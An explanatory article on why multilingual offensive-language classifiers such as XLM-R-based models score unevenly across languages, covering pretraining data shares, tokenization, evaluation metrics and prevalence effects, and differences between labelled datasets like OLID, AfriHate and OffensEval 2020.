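# Why multilingual offensive-language classifiers perform unevenly across languages, and how they are tested for it

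## What a multilingual offensive-language classifier does and how it errs

A multilingual offensive-language classifier is a program that estimates whether a post written in any of several languages is offensive. Social media platforms use these classifiers to remove posts or queue them for a human moderator, and researchers use them to count abuse in collections too large to read. Few languages have enough labelled posts to support a good classifier of their own, so developers often train a single model to cover many. The model's quality varies by language. It can miss much of the abuse in one language and flag harmless posts in another, yet still have a good average score.

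### Offensive, hateful, toxic

Offensive language means insults, threats, profanity and other objectionable language, whoever the target is. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which had annotators classify 240,000 tweets, gives "Stop spewing rubbish, fool" as an example. Hate speech is the narrower category of abuse aimed at a protected group, or at a person for belonging to one. A mild example from *HateDay* is "Venezuelans are useless". Toxicity is a looser label that some tools use for rude, abusive or hateful text. Google's Perspective API, a widely used scoring service, applies it to rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments "likely to make people leave a discussion" (quoted in *Collaborative Content Moderation in the Fediverse*, 2025). "Nobody here cares what you think" would probably qualify, though it contains no swear word and attacks no group.

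Datasets define offensive language differently. Tonneau and colleagues give every tweet exactly one label, so their offensive class excludes hate speech, while other datasets treat hate speech as a type of offensive language. These definitions determine what counts as a mistake. For example, flagging the "fool" tweet is correct for an offensive-language classifier but a mistake for a hate speech classifier.

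### From post to decision

Many of these classifiers start from XLM-RoBERTa (XLM-R), a pretrained multilingual encoder, which turns text in many languages into numbers a classifier can use. Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, trained it on more than two terabytes of filtered web text in 100 languages, with far more text for some languages than for others. This pretraining needs no labels because the model learns by predicting hidden parts of the text from the rest. The base version has 270 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and the large version has 550 million.

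Suppose someone posts "Eres un idiota", Spanish for "you are an idiot". A tokenizer first cuts the post into subword tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list of about 250,000 shared by all the languages. A common word may stay whole, while a rare or misspelt one breaks into fragments. Each token becomes a list of numbers, and the encoder passes these lists through 12 layers in the base version or 24 in the large one. Every layer adjusts each token's numbers based on the other tokens, so "idiota" ends up with different values after "eres un" than after "no eres un". Classifiers commonly use the final numbers for a special marker at the start of the post as a summary of the whole post.

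A small classification layer turns that summary into a score. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, write out the step for mBERT, an older multilingual encoder, and it works the same way for XLM-R. If h is the summary, the layer computes

z = Wh + b,

where W and b hold the layer's own parameters and z has one entry per class. With two classes, the score for "offensive" is

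p = e^(z_offensive) / (e^(z_offensive) + e^(z_harmless)).

If the Spanish post gets 1.9 for offensive and 0.3 for harmless, p is about 0.83. In the last step, the system flags the post if p is at or above a threshold. With the same post and encoder, the system flags "Eres un idiota" at a threshold of 0.5 but leaves it up at 0.9.

Other systems machine-translate posts into English and run an English classifier on the result, and the newer Perspective models work on characters instead of subword tokens (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026, *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models*).

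### How the classifier gets its labels

Pretraining does not teach XLM-R what people find offensive, and W and b start out as random values. During fine-tuning, the developer runs labelled posts through the system, compares each score with the human label, and adjusts the classification layer, and usually the encoder too, to reduce the error.

Pant and Dadu (2020), in *Cross-lingual Inductive Transfer to Detect Offensive Language*, use a typical training method. They fine-tuned one XLM-R model on labelled tweets in English, Turkish, Greek, Arabic and Danish, one language after another, with two passes through each. The amounts of data were very uneven, with 31,277 tweets in Turkish and 2,960 in Danish. This still counts as training in the target language, because the training data included labelled examples in all five languages.

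Pant and Dadu ran the finished model on German tweets without training it on any German labels. This method, called zero-shot transfer, relies on the encoder representing similar meanings in similar ways across languages. The model labelled 78.1% of the tweets correctly, against 79.4% for a system trained on German labels. The gap was wider on F1, a measure explained below, at 0.700 against 0.770.

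Few-shot training lies in between, using a small number of labelled posts in the target language. Ren and colleagues tried 50, 200 and 500. When labels are this scarce, other encoders can outperform XLM-R. *Collaborative Content Moderation in the Fediverse* fine-tuned several encoders on posts from servers of the social network Mastodon. With 128 labelled posts, mBERT's macro-F1 was 14.54% higher than that of XLM-R base.

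Users of a ready-made classifier may rely on zero-shot transfer without noticing. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) lists openly available toxicity classifiers built on XLM-R, including one that supports seven languages and one that supports nine. Both will also score posts in XLM-R's other languages, and those scores look no different from the scores for supported languages.

### Two errors and the measures built on them

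A classifier errs when it flags a harmless post or fails to flag an offensive one. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless posts it flags. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of offensive posts it does not flag.

On a platform that removes flagged posts, a false positive silences someone who did nothing wrong. *Right-wing German Hate Speech on Twitter* (2019) describes a model that linked "Diät", German for "diet", to hate speech because its training data held many hateful tweets about "Diätenerhöhung", a pay rise for politicians. People discussing their weight therefore risked being flagged. For *ALTO* (2026), Zhang, Nyagwencha and colleagues collected posts in Levantine Arabic, African French and Swahili and labelled them for online abuse of women and gender minorities. Their fine-tuned models flagged a French post whose author complained that a man had taken her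 for "une go facile". The phrase is local slang for a promiscuous girl, and she was using it in a reclaimed way.

When a classifier misses abuse, the abuse stays visible to the person it targets. Zhang and colleagues tested four existing systems on the African French posts and found that they missed between 40% and 48% of the animosity, a category that is often covert.

Published evaluations seldom report these two rates directly. They more often give recall, which is the share of offensive posts that the system flags (one minus the miss rate), and precision, which is the share of flagged posts that really are offensive. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

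F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The F1 score is low whenever precision or recall is low. Macro-F1 is the equally weighted average of two F1 scores, one with "offensive" as the class to find and one with "harmless".

### Equal errors, unequal scores

Recall is calculated only from offensive posts, and the false-positive rate only from harmless ones. Precision is calculated from both, so it depends on prevalence, the share of posts in the sample that are offensive. Suppose a classifier has a false-positive rate of 5% and a miss rate of 20% in each of two languages, and it is run on 10,000 posts in each. In the samples, 40% of the posts in language A are offensive and 1% of those in language B.

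| | Language A (40% offensive) | Language B (1% offensive) |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive posts flagged | 3,200 of 4,000 | 80 of 100 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 300 of 6,000 | 495 of 9,900 |
| Precision | 91% | 14% |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| F1 | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.88 | 0.61 |

A speaker of either language runs the same risk of a wrongful flag, and a target of abuse has the same chance that the system catches it. Yet F1 makes the classifier look excellent in A and nearly useless in B. For a moderator the low precision in B is real enough, since about six of every seven flagged posts are harmless. It just isn't evidence that the model handles language B worse. In general, with prevalence π, miss rate m and false-positive rate f,

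precision = π(1 − m) / [π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f].

As π shrinks, the harmless posts swamp the offensive ones, even at a small f.

Both columns have counterparts in real data. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) describes a set of 6,600 Spanish tweets, 41.5% of them hateful, gathered partly through derogatory keywords and the accounts of known haters. Tonneau and colleagues sampled tweets at random and found that hate speech averaged 0.7% of tweets, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India.

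Pant and Dadu's results show how a comparison between languages can mislead when the share of offensive tweets differs. In their dataset, 33% of the English tweets were offensive but only 13% of the Danish ones. On the validation tweets, F1 was 0.709 for English and 0.676 for Danish. The published precision and recall imply that the model flagged about 13% of harmless English tweets and under 5% of harmless Danish ones, while it missed similar shares of offensive tweets (31% and 33%). If a third of the Danish tweets had been offensive, the same error rates would have produced an F1 of about 0.76, well above the English figure. These numbers are rough because the Danish validation set held only some 300 tweets. Accuracy was higher for Danish (91.5%) than for English (80.8%), but it is also a poor basis for comparison, because labelling every Danish tweet harmless would already score 87%.

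A more drastic case comes from Zhang and colleagues, who ran Perspective on two French test sets. In the first, 45% of the posts were abuse of women or gender minorities; in the second, 3%. Recall hardly moved, from 0.748 to 0.769. The false-positive rate, again worked out from the published figures, rose from about 46% to 53%. F1 fell from 0.643 to 0.078. (The false-positive rates are so high partly because abuse on other grounds, which Perspective is also meant to flag, counts as an error under these labels.)

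A model that has learned nothing can also get a misleadingly high F1 score when offensive posts are common in the test set. Adl Zarabi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness and Limitations of Open-Weight LLMs*, fine-tuned several encoders for Danish, and one of them ended up flagging every post. Its F1 was 0.66 on a test set that was half offensive, the highest of any encoder fine-tuned in the standard way. At the corpus's natural rate of 13% offensive posts, its F1 would be about 0.23.

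Two other measures, AUC and average precision, don't depend on a fixed threshold. AUC is the probability that a random offensive post scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. It doesn't change when only prevalence changes. It also doesn't reflect where the scores lie relative to the threshold, so a classifier can have a high AUC and still catch almost no offensive posts at the threshold in use. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall as the threshold is lowered. Tonneau and colleagues use it because it suits data in which hate is rare. But it does change with prevalence, and random scores would give an average precision of about 0.40 in language A and 0.01 in language B.

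### What a good average can hide

Even when offensive posts are equally common in every language, overall error rates can hide how often a classifier wrongly flags harmless posts and misses offensive ones in a particular language. Suppose 90% of a platform's posts are in a language where the classifier wrongly flags 3% of harmless posts and misses 10% of offensive ones. The other 10% are in a language where it wrongly flags 12% and misses 45%. Across all posts, the false-positive rate is 3.9% and the miss rate is 13.5%. These rates look acceptable, but they are far lower than those in the smaller language. Comparing languages properly requires specific measures, all of which need separate results for each language.

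F1 also combines misses and false positives into one score. On the Swahili posts of Zhang and colleagues, the larger version of GPT-OSS-Safeguard, a large language model that OpenAI tuned for safety work, reached an F1 of 0.515. A multilingual encoder that they fine-tuned on their own data reached 0.674. The encoder missed far fewer attacks on women, with a miss rate of 18% compared with 61% for GPT-OSS-Safeguard. But its false-positive rate, calculated from their error table, was 37%, compared with about 7%. Which classifier is better depends on what happens to flagged posts, which F1 does not take into account.

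### Encoders beside large language models in 2026

Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, now do much of this work. A moderator can give one a written policy and a post and ask whether the post breaks the policy. At Meta, LLMs had replaced roughly half of all human moderation requests in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the company was testing more advanced LLM-based tools and planning to cut back on outside moderators. Perspective will close on 31 December 2026; Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites lower demand for a standalone tool.

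The evidence is mixed on whether LLMs or fine-tuned encoders detect abuse better. In the Danish experiments of Adl Zarabi and colleagues, several LLMs with a suitable prompt and no training on the task beat the fine-tuned encoders. Those encoders had at most 680 balanced training posts, and some of them collapsed. Zhang and colleagues found that encoders fine-tuned on their data had a higher F1 than GPT-OSS-Safeguard in all three languages. The encoders had been trained on labelled posts from the same collection as the test posts and the LLM had not, which probably explains much of the difference. Neither team tested the strongest LLMs of 2026. In *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations*, Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen (2026) call the comparison an open question but fine-tune encoders because these run on small machines at reasonable speed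 and cost.

The encoder's clearest advantage is that it needs less compute, which Ren and colleagues consider decisive where a system must score every incoming post. *Common Corpus* (2025) describes a small multilingual toxicity encoder that processes 100,000 texts in 5 minutes, while an LLM with 8 billion parameters takes 3.4 hours. The paper reports that the two detect toxicity about equally well, but this is less impressive because the encoder was trained on the LLM's labels.

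Changing the model does not remove uneven performance. In Meta's tests, its LLMs made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more violations. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, employees told the Guardian in November that the systems take down posts they should leave alone and have particular trouble with nuance in languages other than English. Meta denies that its moderation is dysfunctional. The employees could be right even if Meta's figures are accurate, because those figures are averages.

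## How pretraining and word splitting favour some languages

Even before it is fine-tuned on labelled posts, a classifier is better prepared for some languages than for others. Its encoder has been pretrained on far more English text than Swahili text, and its tokenizer splits words into more pieces in some languages than in others.

### Filling in hidden words

XLM-R is pretrained to fill in blanks. In the sentence "You are such an idiot", for example, the training program might hide "idiot". The model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of being the missing one, and the program adjusts the model's parameters to make "idiot" more probable. *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models* (2019) describes the usual procedure, in which the program picks 15% of the tokens in a stretch of text, replaces 80% of these with a mask symbol and 10% with a random word,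 and leaves the other 10% unchanged. The model has to predict the original token in all three cases.

By filling in many such blanks, the model learns that "idiot" and "moron" appear in similar places, which a classifier can use later. The model can learn this only for words that occur often enough in its training text, so the amount of text in each language matters.

### How XLM-R divides its training

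XLM-R's training text includes 300.8 GiB of English and 1.6 GiB of Swahili, a ratio of 188 to 1. To keep the large languages from crowding out the small ones, the developers drew on small languages more often than their size alone would warrant. The formula comes from XLM-R's predecessor, XLM, which *Cross-lingual Language Model Pretraining* (2019) introduced:

p_i = n_i / Σ_k n_k

q_i = p_i^α / Σ_j p_j^α

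Here n_i is the number of sentences in language i, p_i is that language's share of all the text, and q_i is the probability that the next piece of training text is in that language. Each language keeps its natural share of the training text when α = 1, and all languages get the same share when α = 0.

Conneau and colleagues report using α = 0.3. If we use gigabytes instead of sentence counts, p is 0.126 for English and 0.00067 for Swahili. Raised to the power 0.3, these become 0.54 and 0.11. The p values of all 100 languages, each raised to the same power, add up to about 18.1, so q is about 3.0% for English and 0.6% for Swahili. This reduces the ratio between the two languages from 188 to about 5.

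The real ratio was probably much larger. Blevins, Gonen and Zettlemoyer (2022) retrained the base version of XLM-R from scratch for *Analyzing the Mono- and Cross-Lingual Pretraining Dynamics of Multilingual Language Models*. They note in an appendix that the original model used α = 0.7, not the published 0.3. Zettlemoyer also co-wrote the XLM-R paper, so the correction is credible. With α = 0.7, English gets about 39 times as much training as Swahili.

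| | Share of text | Share of training if α = 0.3 | Share of training if α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 12.6% | 3.0% | 7.7% |
| Hindi (Devanagari script) | 0.8% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Swahili | 0.07% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.02% | 0.4% | 0.09% |

Sampling a language with little text more often also has limited benefit, because it only repeats the same sentences. Conneau and colleagues found that a model of this kind usually needs at least a few hundred megabytes of text to learn a language. Seven of XLM-R's 100 languages, including Oromo and Xhosa, have only about 100 megabytes each.

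In one experiment, they trained separate single-language models, first on Wikipedia and then on the larger web collection, and tested them on XNLI, a benchmark in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The extra web text raised accuracy from 60.1% to 70.8% in Swahili but only from 84.5% to 86.7% in English. Since each model covered one language, competition between languages can't explain the difference.

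Across the 15 XNLI languages, Blevins and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.77 between the amount of pretraining text and accuracy. Grammatical similarity to English was just as strongly related to accuracy. With so few languages, it is hard to tell how much each factor contributes.

### The curse of multilinguality

All of a model's languages share one set of parameters, so adding a language can help related ones, especially those with little text, but leaves less capacity for each. Conneau and colleagues named the point where the loss of capacity outweighs the benefit the "curse of multilinguality".

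"Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale" (Conneau et al., 2020) compares models of equal size pretrained on Wikipedia text in 7 to 100 languages. Going from 7 languages to 15 improved accuracy on XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, especially in low-resource languages. Beyond 15, accuracy fell across all languages. Average accuracy was 71.8% for the 7-language model and 67.7% for the 100-language model.

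A larger model can recover some of the performance lost when pretraining covers more languages. "Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale" found that a 30-language model matched a 7-language one once its network was widened. An even wider 100-language model still lagged behind, which the paper attributes to keeping the vocabulary at 150,000 tokens.

However, a separate model for each language is not always better. In the same paper, single-language models trained on web text averaged 77.5% over seven languages. One model pretrained on all seven scored 76.2% after fine-tuning on English examples alone, but 80.0% after fine-tuning on translated examples in every language, so the benefit of sharing labelled examples outweighed the disadvantage of sharing parameters.

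The final XLM-R, trained on more text and with a larger network, narrowed the gap between languages but did not close it. After fine-tuning on English examples, mBERT scored 82.1% in English and 50.4% in Swahili, while the large XLM-R scored 89.1% and 73.9%. Fine-tuning XLM-R on translations in all 15 languages raised Swahili to 78.0%, still 11 points below English. Translation errors in the training examples may account for some of that gap.

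### One vocabulary for a hundred languages

The developers built XLM-R's shared vocabulary with an algorithm that keeps strings useful for encoding text sampled from all the languages. This favours well-represented languages, whose common words tend to get their own tokens.

In the usage notes that Conneau and colleagues published with the model, the tokenizer turns "Bonjour le monde" into five tokens: a start marker, one token for each of the three French words, and an end marker. A rarer word might be split into three or four fragments, each of which also occurs in many unrelated words. The encoder then has to derive the word's meaning from the combination, and it may not have had enough training in that language to do so.

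The usual measure of splitting is fertility, the average number of tokens per word. "Bonjour le monde" split into three tokens has a fertility of 1, the minimum for a tokenizer that works within words. *How Good is Your Tokenizer?* (2020) used fertility to compare tokenizers and found that mBERT's tokenizer splits words in Arabic, Finnish, Korean, Russian and Turkish much more than single-language tokenizers do.

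*Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) measured how many pieces XLM-R and mBERT split selected words into in 42 languages. XLM-R used 2.05 pieces per word in Persian, 2.14 in English and 3.21 in Hungarian, the only language above 3. mBERT, which has a smaller vocabulary, ranged from 2.05 in English to 4.75 in Greek, with 22 languages above 3.

These figures don't closely match the amount of training text. XLM-R trained on slightly more Hungarian (58.4 GiB) than French (56.8 GiB). Hungarian builds long words out of many suffixes, so some of the splitting may follow the grammar and do little harm. *Beyond Fertility* (2025) criticises the measure because it can't distinguish splits that a language needs from splits caused by a poor share of the vocabulary. *Allocating Large Vocabulary Capacity for Cross-lingual Language Model Pre-training* (2021) notes that it is hard to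 tell whether a language has enough of the shared vocabulary.

Script also matters because languages written in the Latin alphabet can share word pieces, while few large languages share a script with Greek or Amharic.

Some evidence suggests that a larger vocabulary helps. Conneau and colleagues raised average XNLI accuracy by 2.8 points when they increased the vocabulary from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens, even though they shrank the rest of the network to keep the total size the same. But this is an average on a general task, so it doesn't show how many insults a classifier misses because the tokenizer split them up.

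LLM tokenizers also split some languages into more tokens than others. *Tokka-Bench* (2026) found that the tokenizer of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, used 1.3 tokens per word for English, while recent tokenizers used between 2.2 and 3.7 for Czech and Polish. According to *The African Language Tax* (2026), earlier research found that the same meaning can take up to about 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. Users of a finished model can't fix this, because the vocabulary is part of the model.

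### Slang, romanised text and mixed languages

Offensive posts are often informal, with words that are stretched ("idiooot"), disguised ("id1ot") or newly coined. The tokenizer splits these words into fragments that rarely appear in that order in the encoder's training data. A classifier that recognises "idiot" may therefore miss a variant that a reader would understand.

Romanised text, which uses Latin letters for a language normally written in another script, has the same problem on a larger scale. A Hindi speaker may type "tum pagal ho" ("you are crazy") instead of "तुम पागल हो". The two versions share no letters and therefore no word pieces, so the encoder has to learn that they mean the same thing. XLM-R's training text contains only 0.5 GiB of romanised Hindi, compared with 20.2 GiB in Devanagari. For Tamil, it contains 0.3 GiB of romanised text and 12.2 GiB in Tamil script. Romanised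 spelling also varies from writer to writer, which spreads the small amount of text over even more forms. Only five languages, all South Asian, have romanised versions listed in the training data.

Mixed-language posts such as "stop being so bewakoof" (Hindi for "stupid") are probably rare in the training text too, because the developers sorted web pages by language and then filtered them. However, XLM-R receives no label stating which language a text is in, and Conneau and colleagues expected this to help it handle switches between languages.

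Sorting such posts by language is unreliable. Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) found in *AfriHate* that existing language-identification tools were often inaccurate on African social media posts, largely because people mix languages and write one language in more than one script. The researchers had to build their own tool. Informality is less of a problem in English. *Beyond Fertility* found that LLM tokenizers split formal and informal English at nearly the same rate.

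### What changes when the encoder changes

If encoders cause part of the unevenness, changing the encoder should change the results for each language. A fair test replaces only the encoder and keeps the labelled posts and training method the same. Otherwise, better labels or more of them could explain an improvement.

To give XLM-R more informal text, *XLM-T* (2021) continued its pretraining on 198 million tweets from May 2018 to March 2020. This exposes the encoder to slang and online spelling, but not to slang that appeared later.

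*AfriHate* is a good dataset for testing classifiers on languages that XLM-R barely covers. It contains tweets in 15 African languages, which native speakers labelled as hateful, abusive or neutral. XLM-R's training text includes only six of these languages by name (Amharic, Hausa, Oromo, Somali, Swahili and Xhosa), with at most 1.6 GiB each. It also includes Arabic, but has no separate entries for the Algerian and Moroccan varieties in *AfriHate*.

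Muhammad and colleagues compared four models built for African languages, using the same labels for each. AfroXLMR, which is XLM-R with further pretraining on African languages, averaged 76.2 on a 100-point F1 scale. AfroXLMR-76L, which covers more of these languages, averaged 76.5, AfriBERTa 72.3 and AfriTeVa V2 68.7. The comparison isolates the choice of model, but it doesn't measure how much the further pretraining improves on XLM-R, because the team left XLM-R out after earlier studies found it weaker.

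Script has the clearest effect. AfriBERTa, whose pretraining included no Arabic script, scored 30.5 on Algerian Arabic, about half of AfroXLMR's 61.2. The gap was much smaller on Moroccan Arabic, where AfriBERTa scored 67.9 and AfroXLMR 80.2. Moroccan had 3,240 training posts and Algerian only 716, so more labels may have made up for some of the missing pretraining. The Moroccan data also includes posts in Latin letters.

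Leaving a language out of pretraining seems to matter less when the pretraining data includes other languages in the same script. AfroXLMR was not pretrained on Tigrinya or Twi, yet it came within two points of AfroXLMR-76L in Tigrinya and slightly beat it in Twi. Tigrinya uses the same script as Amharic, and Twi uses Latin letters.

In Yoruba, AfriTeVa V2 scored 79.9, while AfriBERTa scored 72.4, barely ahead of AfroXLMR. These results don't support Muhammad and colleagues' claim that AfriBERTa did best in Yoruba because of its African tokenizer. No experiment changed the tokenizer alone, so its effect can't be separated from other differences between the models.

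A better encoder can't make up for missing examples. Only 150 of the 4,879 Yoruba tweets are labelled hateful. In one run, AfroXLMR-76L reached an F1 of 84 for abusive tweets and 81 for neutral ones, but only 7 for hateful ones. GPT-4o, an LLM from 2024, scored 53 on the hateful tweets with 20 labelled examples in its prompt.

Belay, Azime and colleagues (2025) ran a better-controlled test in *AfroXLMR-Social*. They continued AfroXLMR's pretraining on 3.56 million sentences from X and news sites, then fine-tuned the original and updated models on the same *AfriHate* labels, so the two differed only in the extra pretraining. Average macro-F1 over 14 languages rose from 65.2 to 69.8.

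Scores rose by 8.3 points for Xhosa, 6.9 for Oromo and 5.3 for Igbo, but fell slightly for Hausa, Somali and Swahili. Languages with more new text did not reliably improve more, since Hausa had about 672,000 new sentences and Igbo 54,000. Tweets do not explain all of the gains either, because the new Xhosa text came entirely from news.

The largest gain, in Yoruba, looks doubtful because the score rose from 53.4 to 77.9 but fell back to 54.8 with one more round of pretraining. Without Yoruba, the average gain is 3.1 points instead of 4.7.

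Scores from the two African papers are not comparable. For the same encoder on Tigrinya, Belay and colleagues report 50.2 and Muhammad and colleagues report 74.5. This gap is far larger than most gains from a new encoder, so the papers must differ in training or scoring.

In *Comparison of Modern Multilingual Text Embedding Techniques for Hate Speech Detection Task*, Vaičiukynas, Danėnas and colleagues (2026) tested six newer embedding models on hateful and toxic comments in three languages. These models turn a whole text into one list of numbers. The researchers left them unchanged and trained the same type of classifier on their output, so only the embedding model varied within each language. The table gives the AUC.

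| Embedding model | Lithuanian | Russian | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jina v3 | 0.887 | 0.972 | 0.837 |
| Multilingual E5 | 0.876 | 0.978 | 0.855 |
| Snowflake Arctic | 0.874 | 0.971 | 0.842 |
| BGE-M3 | 0.874 | 0.970 | 0.828 |
| Potion | 0.830 | 0.934 | 0.777 |
| Gemma | 0.826 | 0.961 | 0.848 |

The ranking depends on the language. Gemma is second in English but last in Lithuanian, behind Potion, which is less than half its size. Replacing Gemma with Jina would raise the score by 0.061 in Lithuanian and lower it by 0.011 in English. Jina's developers fine-tuned it on 30 languages that include Latvian, a close relative of Lithuanian, which may explain its lead in Lithuanian. Multilingual E5, the best model in Russian and English, started from the large version of XLM-R.

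The scores can't be compared across languages because the datasets differ. The Lithuanian set has 12,054 comments from one project, while the English set combines 360,493 texts from many projects with different labelling rules. The Russian scores may be high only because the Russian test is easier. Fine-tuning the embedding models themselves could also change the ranking.

For the newest general-purpose encoders, most published evidence comes from other tasks. *mmBERT* (2025) reports that its model, intended to replace XLM-R, averages 54.1 on a broad multilingual benchmark, against 52.4 for XLM-R. On a different set of tasks, *MrBERT* (2026) reports 77.8 for mmBERT and 75.4 for XLM-R base, with a clear advantage in question answering. Dencker and colleagues have since fine-tuned mmBERT, XLM-R large, XLM-T and Multilingual E5 for a task that includes hate speech. A two-point lead on general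 tasks is weak evidence of how well a model detects abuse in a particular language. Gemma, for example, does well on a broad benchmark that includes Lithuanian but came last on the Lithuanian comments.

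## How labels and test data differ between languages

The unevenness between languages comes partly from the encoder and partly from the labelled posts. Researchers usually build a separate dataset for each language, with its own source of posts, definition of offensive language and annotators. If a classifier has an F1 of 0.85 in Greek and 0.75 in Danish, the score may be lower in Danish simply because the Danish test is harder.

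### Definitions and borderline cases

Definitions of hate speech vary even within one language. *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (2025) found that English hate speech datasets often lack a definition or use definitions of very different scope, and that most research teams invent new labels instead of reusing existing ones. According to *xList-Hate* (2026), such inconsistency is one reason classifiers score much lower on datasets they weren't trained on.

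For *Explain the Flag*, Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026) had three people relabel each of 1,600 English, French and Greek tweets from existing datasets. The labellers used the United Nations' definition of hate speech, which covers attacks on people for who they are but not ordinary insults. The new majority labels matched the old ones for 72% of the Greek tweets, 66% of the English and 57% of the French, compared with about 50% if the new labels had been assigned by coin toss.

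The annotators contradicted one another on only 10% of the French tweets, compared with 29% of the English ones, so careless relabelling can't explain the French result. The Greek dataset was built for offensive language, so its old labels covered many insults that attack no group. The old English labels, by contrast, often missed tweets that clearly demeaned a group. The team chose tweets to cover many target groups and to include roughly equal numbers of hateful and harmless ones, so these percentages don't describe the full datasets.

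The rule for labeling borderline tweets also affects the gap between languages. Liartis and colleagues built a detector on Claude Sonnet 3.7, an LLM from 2025. With labels decided by majority vote, its F1 was 0.90 in English and 0.93 in French. When tweets were labeled harmless if annotators disagreed or any of them was unsure, the same predictions scored 0.62 in English and 0.84 in French, widening the gap from 0.03 to 0.22.

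### How researchers find the posts

Most posts are harmless, so finding enough abuse by labelling a random sample is expensive. Researchers therefore search for words that tend to appear in offensive posts. *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media* (Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues, 2019) used this method to collect the 14,100 English tweets in OLID, the Offensive Language Identification Dataset. The share of tweets that were offensive depended heavily on the search term: 5.9% for "they are", 21.0% for "you are" and 38.0% for "liberals". Among tweets that Twitter had marked as unsafe, the share was 58.9%.

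The OLID team wanted about 30% of the dataset to be offensive, so it dropped "they are" and other search terms that returned few offensive tweets, and took half of the tweets from political searches. Because the team chose this balance, it doesn't show how common offensive tweets are in English.

*Overview of the HASOC track at FIRE 2020* (2021) points out that keyword lists also limit a dataset to the words and subjects their compilers happen to remember. It cites evidence that the classifiers that do best on such datasets do substantially worse on datasets collected with other keywords.

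As a result, the "hate" class can contain different things in different languages. *AfriHate*, a collection of 15 datasets released by Muhammad and colleagues, has 2,799 tweets attacking people for their ethnicity in Swahili and 32 in Hausa. Amharic has 902 attacks on ethnicity and 15 on gender, while Xhosa has 94 on ethnicity and 111 on gender. A classifier that detects attacks on ethnicity but not on gender could do well in Amharic and badly in Xhosa, even if it processed both languages equally well.

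The way researchers collect posts affects how reliable the labels look. Agreement between the *AfriHate* annotators ranged across languages from 0.46 to 0.81, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Muhammad and colleagues suggest that Kinyarwanda and Twi had the highest agreement partly because people had hand-picked tweets that already looked abusive.

Datasets in different languages also draw on different platforms and countries. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *From Languages to Geographies*, surveyed 75 hate speech datasets in eight languages. Eleven of the 12 Arabic datasets came from Twitter alone, but only 12 of the 29 English ones did. The researchers also used location data to estimate where the people who wrote the tweets lived. Most lived in a few countries, chiefly Jordan for Arabic, Chile and Spain for Spanish, and the United States and United Kingdom for English.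 A good score on the Arabic data is therefore weak evidence that a classifier works on posts from Morocco or Iraq. The English finding is the least certain, because the team could locate the users behind only 8% of the English posts.

Some of these differences are easy to remove. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026) uses datasets in 14 languages, collected between about 2016 and 2023. To equalise size and class balance, it takes about 4,500 hateful posts and as many others from each language with enough data. It also counts every label other than hate speech, such as "offensive" or "abusive", as non-hate. All the datasets then have the same two labels, but the non-hate class may contain many insults in one language and mostly small talk in another. The test is probably harder in the first language, because insults look more like hate speech than small talk does.

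### One labelling scheme in five languages

In a larger attempt to produce comparable data, Zampieri, Nakov and colleagues ran OffensEval 2020, a competition with datasets in Arabic, Danish, English, Greek and Turkish (*SemEval-2020 Task 12*, 2020). All five datasets used OLID's definition, under which a post is offensive if it contains inappropriate language, an insult or a threat. Swearing about one's job therefore counts, even though it attacks nobody.

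145 teams submitted results. The table shows the best macro-F1 in each language and the score of Galileo, the only team that reached the top three in every language. Galileo used XLM-R models trained on data from all five languages. The last column shows the score of a program that never flags anything.

| Language | How the organisers found the posts | Offensive share of test set | Best score | Galileo | Never flagging |
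|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Random tweets, sorted by classifiers | 28% | 0.920 | 0.920 | 0.419 |
| Arabic | Tweets that address someone directly | 20% | 0.902 | 0.899 | 0.444 |
| Greek | Trending hashtags, insults and "you are" | 28% | 0.852 | 0.851 | 0.420 |
| Turkish | Random tweets containing common words | 20% | 0.826 | 0.826 | 0.444 |
| Danish | Facebook, Reddit and newspaper comments, half found through abusive terms | 12% | 0.812 | 0.802 | 0.467 |

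These scores are dated, but the ranking is still useful. English seems to be the easiest language and Danish the hardest, even when a single team uses the same general approach across languages.

Results from Pant and Dadu, who also entered the competition, cast doubt on that reading. Their XLM-R model scored highest on the English test, at 0.919, and between 0.759 and 0.848 on the other four. But English ranked last on the tenth of their training data that they held back for validation. The published precision and recall imply a macro-F1 of about 0.78 on the English validation tweets, which came from OLID, and between 0.81 and 0.83 on the other languages.

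The way the organisers built the English test probably explains this. They used four classifiers trained on OLID to label random tweets, and people then checked the tweets marked as offensive. The organisers also added 2,500 tweets that the classifiers had marked as harmless, which nobody checked. If the classifiers overlooked a certain kind of insult, it was either missing from the test or labelled harmless, so a new model that also overlooked it would lose no points.

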